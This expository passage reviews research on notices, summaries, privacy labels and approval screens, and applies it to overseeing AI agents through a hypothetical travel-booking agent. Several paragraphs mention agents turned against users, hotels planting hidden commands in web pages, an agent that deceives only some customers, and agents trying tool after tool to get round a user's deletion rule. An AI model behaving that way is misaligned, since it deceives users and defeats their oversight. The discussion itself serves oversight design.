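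People can miss a problem even when they make an effort to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people as they oversaw coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that their agent had been turned against them.

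Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects in some tasks than in others. A user in that position can't tell from their own confidence which request needs a closer look.

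## Experiments on summaries and simpler wording

A traveller who will never read 10,000 words of instructions might read a ten-word summary. Researchers and regulators have long tried to help people by shortening licences, privacy policies and consent forms or rewriting them in plainer language.

A summary works if people read it, understand it and use it to make a decision they are happy with. These three outcomes are easy to confuse. For example, a traveller might read the line "This app lists partner hotels first" but misunderstand it, assuming that partner hotels come first because they are cheaper. Another traveller might understand the line and still book the first hotel, perhaps because they like it. The best test of whether the summary helped is therefore whether people are happy with their choices, but few experiments measure this.

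### Short notices about spyware

In *Noticing Notice*, Good, Grossklags and colleagues (2007) measured reading time, decisions and regret in one experiment on spyware, which collects private data or shows unwanted advertising, often after disclosing this in its licence. They paid 222 people $20 each to decide whether to install three real products with the brand names removed: a weather service, a browser toolbar and a file-sharing program. Nearly all the participants were aged 25 or under.

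One group saw only the licence. Another also saw a short summary of it before installing, and a third saw the same summary just after installing, with a chance to uninstall. At the end, the researchers showed everyone the summaries and asked whether they would install each program. They counted anyone who had kept a program but now said no as regretting it. The lower half of the table shows the share of people who kept a program multiplied by the share of those people who regretted it.

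| | Licence only | Summary before installing | Summary after installing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the weather service | 70.3% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| Kept the toolbar | 90.6% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| Kept the file-sharing program | 85.9% | 30.8% | 23.8% |
| Kept the weather service and regretted it | 68.8% | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| Kept the toolbar and regretted it | 34.4% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| Kept the file-sharing program and regretted it | 70.3% | 20.5% | 12.5% |

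The summaries cut regretted installations by more than half for every program. The toolbar remained fairly popular with them, so people were not simply refusing everything. Everyone who uninstalled a program after seeing the summary had already clicked past a screen with the full licence.

Reading time depended on when the summary appeared. When it appeared before installation, people who went on to install the weather service spent an average of 3.4 seconds on the summary, and people who declined spent 59.2 seconds. When it appeared after installation, people who kept the program spent 14.5 seconds on the summary, and people who removed the program spent 30.2 seconds. Good and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of an installation are too absorbed in the steps to notice a warning, and that people who have finished notice it but may already feel invested in the program.

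Even so, 70% of the people who installed the weather service after seeing the summary later regretted it. This figure may be too high, because people saw the summary with the final question, when they had nothing else to do and no program to gain. The regret figures also cover only people who kept a program, and some who refused one might have enjoyed it. Refusing was easy in the laboratory because nobody there had an immediate need to share a file.

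### Warnings that people understood and ignored

In a later experiment, a much blunter notice had almost no effect. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) had a market research firm run a survey about risky sexual behaviour and randomly varied the format of its privacy notice. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an early version, in which respondents saw one of six forms of the same policy or a blank screen. The policy warned that the organisers would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not lock it up. Some versions followed official advice to use clear titles, concrete examples and active language. People who saw the policy were satisfied with it, and so were those who saw the blank screen.

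The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a literature review for the British government, describes an experiment with 1,484 participants that tested a warning box listing only the five most unexpected practices. Those who saw the box answered an average of 1.53 out of five questions correctly, compared with less than one for the other formats, but they revealed about as much about themselves as everyone else.

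In *The Failure of Transparency*, Ben-Shahar (2017) told a congressional hearing that people don't read such warnings in any format and that disclosure rules are "entirely ineffective". The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the higher scores imply that some people read the box. The better-supported conclusion is that a small gain in understanding did not change what they revealed. Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that disclosure fails, and worried that readers would distrust results that agreed with it. The two researchers therefore circulated a draft of their paper before collecting the data, which made it harder to change the design later to suit the findings.

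The spyware summaries may have worked better because they concerned nuisances that the participants already disliked, such as pop-up advertisements, and because participants lost nothing by declining a program. The survey respondents had already agreed to take part, and the harm was that their data might be sold at some unknown time. Neither experiment varied these factors, so this explanation is a guess.

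Adding warnings can also change decisions without further improving understanding. Public Citizen's *Joshua Mitts Experiment on Mandatory Disclosure* describes a test in which people chose between providers, one of which displayed a pop-up about its unexpected terms. Understanding rose by 9–10% with either three or six warnings, but three had virtually no effect on people's choices, while six led 20–30% fewer people to choose that provider. People seem to have reacted more to the number of warnings than to their content. A travel app that warns users about six odd but harmless instructions could therefore lose more customers than one that warns about three harmful ones.

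More explicit wording may not change what people think they have agreed to. The University of Chicago Law School also reports an experiment in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit extracts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's analysis of emails. The participants appeared to read closely. Whichever version they saw, many believed they had authorised practices they considered highly intrusive. An operator that replaces "we personalise your trip" with "our agent reads your email" would be more honest, but its customers might have the same beliefs about their rights.

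Stating a concrete cost seems to have more influence. The Behavioural Insights Team cites an experiment by Bertrand and Morse with 1,451 customers of 77 payday loan shops. Highlighting the dollar fees for extending a loan reduced borrowing over the next four months by 11%. A traveller might similarly be told that a hotel is "£60 more than a similar hotel nearby", which is more directly relevant to the booking than a general statement about partners.

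### What short versions leave out

Summaries improve understanding when people have a reason to read them. In 2018 the Behavioural Insights Team ran randomised trials with samples chosen to represent the British population. Participants knew they would be asked eight questions and earn about 10p for each correct answer. In one trial, 1,812 people saw a checkout page for a T-shirt. Those who had only a link to the terms answered 3.4 questions correctly on average, while those who also saw four key terms as short questions and answers got 4.6. Those who saw the full terms in a scrollable box got 4.3.

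Most of the gain from the summary came from questions about the four terms it contained. People did no worse on the other terms, so the summary didn't distract from them. It didn't make people more likely to open the full terms either. But in another of the trials, with 1,832 people, labelling a privacy policy a "5 min read" raised the share who opened it from about 16% to 33%. An accurate label for the traveller's 10,000 words of instructions would be "40 min", and the researchers did not test whether a long estimate discourages people from opening the document.

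A third trial, with 1,867 people, used the privacy policy of a pet insurance comparison website. Presenting the policy's main points with icons raised scores by 6.8% but lowered people's trust in the company and their interest in using it. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that people may have understood more clearly that the company could earn money from their data. If so, companies have a commercial reason to avoid the most informative summaries.

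The same trial tested a *layered* notice, which shows a short version first and puts the detail behind links or headings. People had to click seven headings to read all the main points. They scored 4.2% lower than people who saw an ordinary paragraph, but the difference could be due to chance.

McDonald, Reeder and colleagues found a clearer problem with layering in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*. In 2008 they gave each of 749 internet users one policy and asked what it allowed. One question was whether the company could use their phone number for telemarketing. People with a layered policy took an average of 5.7 minutes and 28% answered correctly, while people with a full policy took 8.2 minutes and 39% answered correctly. Both results are poor, since guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. People still rated the layered policies as easier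 to understand (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.4), so asking users whether they like a summary is a bad way to test it.

People made errors mainly because the short version left information out and few of them went on to read the full policy. One question asked whether the company linked to a form for leaving its email marketing list. The short version of the publisher O'Reilly's policy included that information, and 92% of its readers answered correctly, compared with 93% of those who read the full policy. They also took only about two-thirds as long. Microsoft's short version linked to a "Web form" without explaining what the form was for, and only 18% answered correctly. A short notice can therefore inform people as well as a long one about the topics its author chose, but leave them worse informed about everything else.

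Simpler wording does not always improve comprehension either. In an older experiment that the Behavioural Insights Team cites, 52 people aged 60 or over read documents about social services. Rewriting four of them to score better on a readability formula did not improve comprehension, but people did understand a document better when skilled writers had simplified it using their own judgement. After its trials, the team wrote a guide for businesses that lists summary tables, shorter terms and simpler language as techniques with "mixed evidence" (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019).

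### Consent forms and conversations in medical research

Medical researchers face the same problem with higher stakes. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) reports that consent forms for clinical research are long and legalistic, and require about eleven years of schooling to read. Some early attempts to simplify them worked. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes a study by Young and others in which people understood a form written for sixth-grade readers significantly better than one written for university graduates.

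A much larger test, the largest randomised study of consent forms up to that time, found no such benefit. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* reports on people joining START, an international trial on when to begin HIV treatment. Neither comprehension nor satisfaction varied with the length and complexity of the form. The short form still saved people some reading and did no harm.

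Conversation may explain part of the difference. People who join a real trial normally talk to staff, who can explain what the form leaves unclear, while volunteers in a reading experiment have only the text. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve understanding and found that enhanced consent forms and extended discussions helped most. In a discussion, the person explaining can find out what someone has misunderstood. But discussions take staff time, which a company with millions of customers is unlikely to provide.

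Better-informed patients may also decide differently. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises 14 systematic reviews, one of which found that people given more information and more time to reflect tended to consent less often. They were also more aware that they were joining research and could withdraw. Researchers recruit fewer people this way, but some of those who declined may have avoided a trial they would not have wanted to join.

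### Four approval screens for an agent

Summaries of an agent's actions serve a narrower purpose than summaries of a contract, because the user is about to make a single decision. Hossain and colleagues split their 80 volunteers equally between four approval screens and recorded 960 decisions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth presented the same facts as the third, organised around a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice example, this screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, and the user had to judge whether that was acceptable.

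| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

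Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which is evidence against making approval prompts as short as possible. The value of the summary is less certain. After adjusting for differences such as task length, the researchers estimated that people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests when shown the stated consequence than when shown the log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the summary may have helped a great deal, done nothing or made decisions slightly worse. The time saving of about five seconds is somewhat more certain.

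The better decisions also took longer. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the fuller screen, up from 16.3 seconds. At 100 prompts a day, which some users of coding agents reach, the fuller screen would add about 28 minutes, raising the daily total from about 27 minutes to 55. This estimate is rough because a few very slow decisions could raise the total without changing the median.

Users would also refuse about six more safe requests in every 100. The added protection depends on how common unsafe requests are. If the experiment's rates held in ordinary use and one request in 100 was unsafe, the fullest screen would stop one more unsafe request than the short description about every three days, while adding about an hour and a half of reading and 19 needless refusals over that time. If one request in 1,000 was unsafe, it would stop one more a month, while adding about 15 hours of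 reading and 190 needless refusals. The extra reading and refusals could be worthwhile to prevent a wiped drive, but not to avoid booking a slightly worse hotel.

Ordinary users would probably skim the fuller screen because they would get used to it and real danger is rare. Skimming would reduce both the screen's benefit and the time it takes. Showing the screen only for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo would avoid most of the reading, if the software can recognise those actions.

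### Summarising an agent's unseen instructions

A good approval screen might show that an agent is about to send the wrong file, but it would not show that a travel company told the agent to leave out cheaper hotels. To learn that, the traveller would need a summary of the instructions, and the first difficulty is deciding who would write it. The operator knows the instructions best but has a reason to be vague, especially if clear summaries reduce customers' trust. The traveller could instead ask the agent, "Do you favour any hotels?", which would be closer to the conversations that help medical patients. But the operator also controls what the agent may disclose, and models' descriptions of their own instructions are not always accurate.

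An AI system could summarise the instructions cheaply and rewrite the summary after each edit. The traveller would find its mistakes hard to spot, because a summary that omits the partner preference reads as smoothly as one that includes it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confidently worded but wrong summary could produce the overreliance their screen is meant to prevent, and they call for an experiment with deliberately false or incomplete summaries. Their own participants saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software that would have to find the consequences, which does so without a language model, flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. When records of the agent's actions were incomplete, it detected 51 of 80 violations spread over several steps, down from 69.

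A 100-word summary of 10,000 words of instructions also leaves out 99% of the text, and the research on layered policies suggests that most people would not look for the rest. The summary's author could soften Nissenbaum's transparency paradox by choosing instructions that affect the traveller's decision, such as a preference for partner hotels, and omitting those that don't, such as a rule about cheerful greetings. But instructions that cause harm only in combination would be easy to miss, because each may look too minor to mention. The approval screen had a similar weakness. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the stated consequence, the same number as with the log.

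Hossain and colleagues linked each stated consequence to the recorded events behind it, so that users who doubted it could check. A summary of an agent's instructions could similarly link "lists partner hotels first" to the prompt sentence it is based on. Users can't check that sentence if the prompt is confidential, but an outside inspector who has read the prompt could vouch for the summary.

The summary also goes out of date when the operator edits the prompt. The approval design offers a partial remedy, since it checks again if the details of an action change after the user has reviewed it. An app could similarly withdraw the traveller's agreement when its instructions change. But xAI edited Grok's prompt three times in one week, and users who had to agree again each time would soon stop reading. Asking again only after important changes would be less tiring, but somebody would have to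 decide which changes are important. If the operator decides, its incentives are no better than when it wrote the summary.

None of these experiments showed people a summary of a system prompt, tool description or skill file, or measured how often people catch mistakes in an AI-written summary of terms. Researchers could run a direct test by giving an agent a harmful operator instruction and showing some travellers an accurate summary, others a summary that leaves the instruction out, and the rest no summary. They would then count how many people in each group accepted a bad booking and how many turned down a good one.

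## Experiments and audits of labels

A *label* is a short disclosure in a fixed format that lets people compare products on the same attributes. A company can choose what to mention in a summary, but on a label it has to answer the same questions as every competitor, on the same scale. Suppose two travel apps each publish a ten-word summary, and one mentions its partner hotels while the other mentions its 24-hour helpline. A traveller can't tell whether the second app has partners too. If both companies had to fill in a line about partner hotels, the traveller could compare their answers, and a blank would look suspicious.

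Standard headings alone don't make a privacy notice easy to use. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2012) describes a law firm's project that gave layered privacy notices standard headings but let companies decide what to write under them. Companies liked the flexibility, but in user tests people did not know where to look for a particular fact and could not tell when the short version of a notice had left it out.

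### Finding facts on a privacy label

Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a "nutrition label" for website privacy in 2009. The label is a table with a row for each kind of data, columns for how the company uses and shares it, and one of four symbols in each cell.

Kelley and Cranor's team first tried to include every element of a detailed technical vocabulary for privacy policies, which overwhelmed people. McDonald and colleagues similarly report in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* that turning an entire policy into a grid of icons and colours did not improve comprehension. Kelley and Cranor's team therefore merged categories. A single row called "preferences" covers a person's tastes, their political and religious affiliations, and the messages they post on the site. Someone who would let a shop record their taste in music but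 not their religion can't tell from this label which of the two it collects. Cranor acknowledges the loss but thinks most people don't need the extra detail.

Kelley, Cesca, Bresee and Cranor tested the label on 764 people recruited online and summarise the results in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers*. Each person saw one of three standardised formats (the full label, a shorter table or a short text), an ordinary full policy or a layered policy, then answered 15 questions about what companies could do with their data. People with any of the standardised formats answered significantly more questions correctly than people with the full policy. They were also 26% to 32% faster than that group and 22% faster than people with the layered policy.

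The standardised text also did well, so the researchers credit the consistent wording and structure more than the table. A company could therefore put a useful label in a chat window or read it aloud, as long as the questions and possible answers stayed the same.

Even with the standardised formats, people found it difficult to compare two policies, which is a serious weakness because comparison is much of a label's purpose. They felt confident that they had understood a single policy whichever format they saw, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well each format worked. Because the researchers paid them to look up the answers, the experiment measures how well a label informs someone who reads it, but can't show how many customers would read it unprompted.

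Better ratings for a format may not lead to different behaviour either. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) compares several formats with an illustrated version that unfolds as people scroll. People rated plain text as significantly less clear, less enjoyable and more tiring than the scrolling version. The nutrition label matched the scrolling version on every rating, within the margin of error. But what people intended to do did not differ reliably between the scrolling version and any other format, including plain text.

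### Choosing with a label

Cranor describes an experiment that tested a simpler label with real purchases. Researchers invited 89 people to a laboratory to buy two items through a new shopping search engine, using their own credit cards. Only one of the items was likely to raise privacy concerns. The researchers arranged for the shops with the best privacy policies to charge the most. Without privacy information, most people bought from the cheapest shop. When the search engine rated each shop's privacy on a five-point scale, a significant number paid extra to use a more protective shop, especially for the sensitive item. The ratings had the most influence when they appeared in the search results, before people had visited the shops.

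This is good evidence that a label can change decisions. The shoppers could see the ratings without clicking on anything, and every shop offered the same item, so the shops differed in little except price and privacy. A traveller comparing hotels also has to weigh location, breakfast and reviews.

Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, tested a label on a more crowded page. Their "Privacy Facts" checklist for phone apps sat between an app's description and its reviews. In an online role-play, 366 people chose between two apps in each of six categories. One app in each pair requested fewer permissions. Some people saw the checklist, and others saw Android's usual permission list, either on the app's main page or in its normal place, after pressing "download". The table shows how many chose the app with fewer permissions.

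| Type of app | Usual list, normal place | Usual list, main page | Privacy Facts checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Nutrition | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| Document scanning | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Streaming music | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracking | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| Average | 42% | 47% | 52% |

On average, the checklist raised the share choosing the less demanding app by about ten percentage points, and roughly half of that gain came from moving the old list. The results for individual categories are less certain. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could easily produce a gap of 12 points between two of them. The gains for word games, nutrition and Twitter apps were larger than that, but the apparent loss for document scanning was only slightly larger.

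The researchers had deliberately made the last two categories harder. One of the music apps was a well-known brand with 50 million downloads, and the flight trackers had different star ratings. The checklist had a weak effect or none in these categories. One participant said the checklist mattered only if it was "the only thing to distinguish between the two apps". A label about an agent's instructions would probably be limited in the same way. It might help a traveller choose between two unfamiliar travel apps, but it would be unlikely to persuade many customers to leave a famous one.

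### Apple's and Google's labels

Apple added privacy labels to its app store in 2020, and Google followed in 2022. In Google's version, called Data Safety, developers declare which of 14 categories of personal data their app collects and which it shares. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) points out that nobody systematically checks these declarations against the app's behaviour, or even against the developer's own privacy policy.

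Khatun and Bello made the second comparison for 6,051 Android apps. The label and the policy disagreed on about a third of the disclosures, mostly because the label left out something in the policy. Over 90% of the apps had at least one inconsistency, but this figure is much less informative than it sounds because a single error could make a consistent app look inconsistent. The researchers used a language model to read the policies and checked each app for up to 28 disclosures (14 categories, for both collection and sharing). If each of 28 checks had an independent 5% chance of error, 76% of consistent apps would appear to have an inconsistency (1 − 0.95²⁸). Isolated errors can't inflate the one-third figure as much.

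A mismatch between a label and a privacy policy also doesn't show which one is wrong. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) found discrepancies between the two for 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. But 64.9% of the games shared a policy with other games, and a shared policy may describe data that some of those games never handle. Silva and colleagues therefore also examined the games' code. The labels covered only 36.4% of the code's potential requests for sensitive data, such as location or financial details, while the policies covered 66.8%. Some of that code may never run, so the true gap could be smaller, but the labels were clearly less complete than the policies they were supposed to simplify.

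Observing apps in use gives stronger evidence. Silva and colleagues cite a study in which Arkalakis and others ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices. Silva and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available on both Apple and Android phones, in which 60% reported different practices on the two, though some may really behave differently on each.

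Many false labels are probably mistakes. According to Silva and colleagues, surveys have found that developers misunderstand the labels, and another group of researchers blamed Google's abstract definitions and a lack of tools for detecting what an app collects. Developers also build apps partly from other companies' components. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), which covers apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, reports 1,127 cases of an app collecting a type of data that its label did not declare. Data collection that directly contradicted the label was much more common in third-party components than in the developers' own code. A travel company that fills in a label for its agent would have the same difficulty, because it does not write the tool descriptions and may not know about the model developer's system messages.

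Developer confusion is a less convincing excuse for other inaccurate labels. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) reports that all 49 apps in the study collected personal details such as phone numbers, which users had to verify under their real names. Yet the Apple labels for 23 of them stated that the app collected no data linked to the user, and six stated that it collected no data at all. Developers might misunderstand what Apple means by "linked", but they are unlikely to overlook the data collected on their own registration pages.

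### Nonsense labels and Internet Explorer

Cranor's account of an earlier standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), shows what can happen when software acts on labels that nobody checks. From 2002, a website could publish its privacy practices as a label in code that browsers could read, so users didn't have to. Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, blocked some cookies (small files that sites use to recognise visitors) if a site's label was missing or unsatisfactory. Companies therefore had a much stronger reason to publish a label than to make it accurate.

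Cranor and colleagues collected short P3P labels from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same false label, which the researchers traced to blog posts and a Microsoft support page that recommended it to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. Amazon's label was a single made-up code, "AMZN", and Facebook's was at one point "HONK". These worked because Internet Explorer rejected only combinations of codes that Microsoft had listed as unacceptable, so it accepted codes it did not recognise.

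Part of the problem was the short label's format, which combined all of a site's data and uses. A site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details private would appear to share both, so an honest company could look worse than it was and have its cookies blocked. The possible answers on a label need to be precise enough that a company can describe itself truthfully without being punished.

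Websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were just as likely to have errors in their P3P labels as other sites, and TRUSTe did not check the labels in its routine reviews. By June 2012, no regulator had publicly taken action over a false P3P label. Private lawsuits were slow. A court initially dismissed one against Amazon, largely because the customers had not alleged any harm, but a judge later allowed one of their claims to proceed.

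A company that cares only about money will tell the truth on a label if

*q* × *F* > *G*

Here *q* is the chance that someone detects a false answer, *F* is the total cost of being caught, including lost customers, and *G* is what the company gains from the falsehood. Suppose a travel company earns an extra $30 on each of 10,000 bookings by steering people to partner hotels, and would lose all of that money if its label disclosed the steering. The falsehood is then worth $300,000. If an inspector has a one-in-five chance of detecting it, being caught has to cost the company more than $1.5 million to deter it. If nobody checks, *q* is zero, and no fine is large enough. A label also needs measurable attributes, because an inspector can't prove that a vague answer is false.

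### Food labels and hygiene grades

Labels might still protect people who never read them, if producers improve their products to avoid a bad entry. *Ask the Experts* (2020), a study of what to put on labels for internet-connected devices, lists as one aim of food labels getting companies to compete to make healthier products without the government dictating recipes. Restaurant hygiene grades are based on the same idea. An inspector grades the kitchen, the owner has to display the grade, and the owner has a reason to clean up even if only a modest number of diners avoid restaurants with bad grades.

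The evidence on food labels in these sources mostly concerns shoppers. Cranor reports that studies of the American law that made nutrition labels compulsory in 1990 found mostly small effects, though the labels were particularly useful to people on a diet. *Ask the Experts* adds that the effect depends on factors such as whether shoppers are buying a product for the first time and how much they know about nutrition. These findings don't establish whether producers changed their recipes because of the labels.

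Cranor also points out that journalists and campaigners use food labels to inform the public. *Men's Health* magazine, for example, ran a list of the worst drinks in America that made headlines around the world. A magazine could publish a similar list of travel apps that favour the most expensive partners. Journalists would need only each app's label, not its full instructions. This could suit companies that want to keep their prompts confidential.

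A company could prepare its agent for an inspection more easily than a restaurant can prepare for a hygiene inspection. A restaurant owner can clean the kitchen just before a visit, but cleaning takes work and the dirt takes time to return. A travel company could delete its agent's instruction to favor partner hotels on the morning of an inspection and restore it that afternoon. Inspectors would therefore need to arrive without warning, pose as ordinary customers to test the agent, or have access to a record of every edit.

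### A label for the trip-booking agent

People have already proposed labels for AI. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) adapts the idea to the data used to train AI systems, and cites the experiments on privacy labels as support. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) also relies on Kelley and colleagues' work to argue that standard privacy labels would help people who have little time to decide. The evidence for both proposals comes from people answering questions about websites. An engineer choosing a dataset may be as willing to study a label as those participants were, but a traveller in a hurry may be less willing.

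A label for the agent's unseen instructions might contain four lines:

| Question | This app's answer | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give the agent instructions? | The model's developer, this company, two tool providers and you | Any names from a public register, plus "you" |
| Do hotels pay to be recommended? | Yes, but payment only decides between similar hotels | No / only between similar hotels / even over better or cheaper hotels |
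| Can the agent hide this if you ask? | No | No / yes |
| When did its instructions last change? | 3 December 2026, 14:10 | A date and time |

An inspector with access to the app's settings could confirm most of the label's first line by listing the sources of text that the app treats as instructions. The line would stay true until the company added a tool or changed how the app handles one, which could happen within minutes or not for months. But the line covers only who is supposed to instruct the agent, so it would not reveal whether a hotel could also instruct it by hiding a command on its web page. To test for this, an inspector could plant commands in test pages and report how often the agent obeyed, for example "3 times in 1,000". That result would hold only for the model version and prompt tested, and for the kinds of attack the inspector thought of.

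Outsiders can test the second line without seeing the prompt if "similar" is defined, for example as the same area and star rating and a price within 5%. Suppose ten similar hotels near Canary Wharf have rooms, and three of them are partners. An impartial agent would put a partner first in about 30% of searches. Over 100 independent searches, chance would rarely shift that figure by more than nine percentage points, so a partner coming first 60 times would be strong evidence of a preference. Detecting a preference that raised the figure only to 33% would take more than 900 searches. Partners might also come first because they are better in some way the definition doesn't cover, so a company accused on this evidence should be able to show the inspector its instructions in response.

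The answer to this second line could become false whenever the company edits its prompt or signs a new partner. If a travel company changed its instructions once a week, an annual inspection would cover one version in 52. Keeping labels accurate as software changes is already the main challenge for phone apps, according to *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025), which mentions automatic label generators as one solution. An app could at least mark its label "not checked since the last change" after each edit.

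Concealment is the hardest of the four to put on a label. An inspector can ask the agent a hundred times, in different words, whether hotels pay for their position. A single false denial would prove the label wrong, but a hundred truthful replies would be much weaker evidence that it is right, because the agent might deceive only certain customers or evade a differently worded question. The line also covers only what the agent does when asked, so an agent that never volunteers the information satisfies it, and most travellers won't think to ask. The second line is more useful to them because it discloses the preference whether or not they ask.

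The date is the easiest line to verify, since the software that stores the prompt can record every edit and update the date at once. It is also the least useful line for choosing an app. A recent date might mean that the company has fixed a spelling mistake or that it has started to favour its partners, and companies that often improve their instructions would look less stable than those that neglect them. The date is most useful to inspectors and returning customers, who can see whether an earlier check still applies. It would also need to cover changes to tool descriptions and the developer's system messages, or the agent's behaviour could change while the date stayed the same.

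### Sorting tools by their consequences

An agent may connect to hundreds of tools, too many for a person to label by hand after every change. Yan built a classifier that uses a language model to label them automatically. It reads a tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts, and labels what the tool can do, such as send, delete or spend. It also labels whether the tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anyone besides the user. Software could then apply a rule such as "never delete anything" to tools from many companies.

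Three people independently labelled 120 tools and agreed closely with one another. Yan used 20 of these tools to refine the classifier's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The classifier's full set of action labels matched the people's for 69.0% of the 100 test tools, and its main action label matched for 90.0%. On all 120 tools, the classifier matched the full set for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a simple keyword search. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the classifier might do better on an ordinary selection.

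Yan also simulated users forbidding each kind of action in turn. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools outside it. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Referral helped so little partly because the classifier's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools. Yet five of ten difficult tools received different action labels when Yan classified them repeatedly.

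A 14% failure rate is more serious for an agent that has several ways to do the same thing. If an agent has five tools that can delete files and the classifier misses each one independently 14% of the time, there is a 53% chance that at least one remains available despite the user's rule. The agent might try each tool in turn until one works. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The accompanying user study used labels checked by hand.

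The people who provided the correct answers saw only the descriptions given to the classifier, and did not run the tools or inspect their code. The 69.0% therefore measures how well the classifier interprets a supplier's description of a tool, and the audits of app-store labels suggest that such descriptions often leave things out. Yan tested ordinary descriptions, not deliberately misleading ones. A supplier could describe a tool that deletes email as "tidying your inbox" to avoid a rule against deletion.

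## Experiments on just-in-time prompts and rules set in advance

A label on a travel app can help the traveller before the agent starts work. After that, the app can either show a *just-in-time prompt*, which is a notice or question that appears just before the action or data use it concerns, or apply a standing rule the traveller has already chosen, such as "never delete anything". The prompt appears when the traveller knows most about the situation, but it interrupts them. A standing rule avoids the interruption, but the traveller has to choose it without knowing everything it will cover.

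### When a notice appears

People remember a privacy notice better if they see it while using the app it describes. In one set of experiments, participants installed and played a history quiz. They saw its privacy notice in the app store, when the app started, during the game or afterwards, and the researchers later asked them what the notice said. Recall was significantly higher when the notice appeared during the game than when it appeared in the store. Better-designed store notices improved recall, but not by as much. Recall shows that people paid attention, though not that they made better decisions.

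In the shopping experiment that Cranor describes, privacy ratings influenced shoppers most when they appeared early, in the search results. Timing mattered less for people who looked at several shops before buying.

These results are compatible, because the shoppers looking at search results were already choosing between shops and could use the ratings, while someone in an app store is choosing a game and may not be thinking about data yet. The best time for a notice is probably just before the decision it could affect. A travel app should therefore disclose its preference for partner hotels beside the list of hotels. By the payment screen, the traveller has already picked a hotel and would have to start again to act on the notice.

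Whether an app explains a permission request may matter more than when it makes the request. *Explanation Beats Context*, by Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, studied both factors in phone apps, and its title sums up the result. People often can't supply the reason themselves. In an online survey of 400 people in the UK, co-written by Koenig, respondents were unsure whether they needed to grant about half of the permissions they were asked about. But the app's developer writes the explanation and may leave out reasons users would dislike. For example, "We need your email to find your meeting times" could be true even if the agent also searches the mailbox for hotel receipts.

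### Requests that users never see

Phone apps use most protected data without any sign to their users. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. Apps made 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. Only a quarter came when the user had a clear sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Android displayed an icon when an app used GPS, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests because apps usually got the location in other ways.

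The phones also took screenshots when apps made certain sensitive requests, such as for location or text messages. At the end of the week, participants reviewed these screenshots and said they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests. Thirty of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. Just over half of the unwanted requests seemed irrelevant to what the app did. For example, one participant could not see why an alarm clock needed their location.

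Prompting the user about every request would be unworkable. Even if the phone prompted the user only about the most sensitive kinds of request, and only when an app obtained the data, the user would see about 5,100 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds around the clock.

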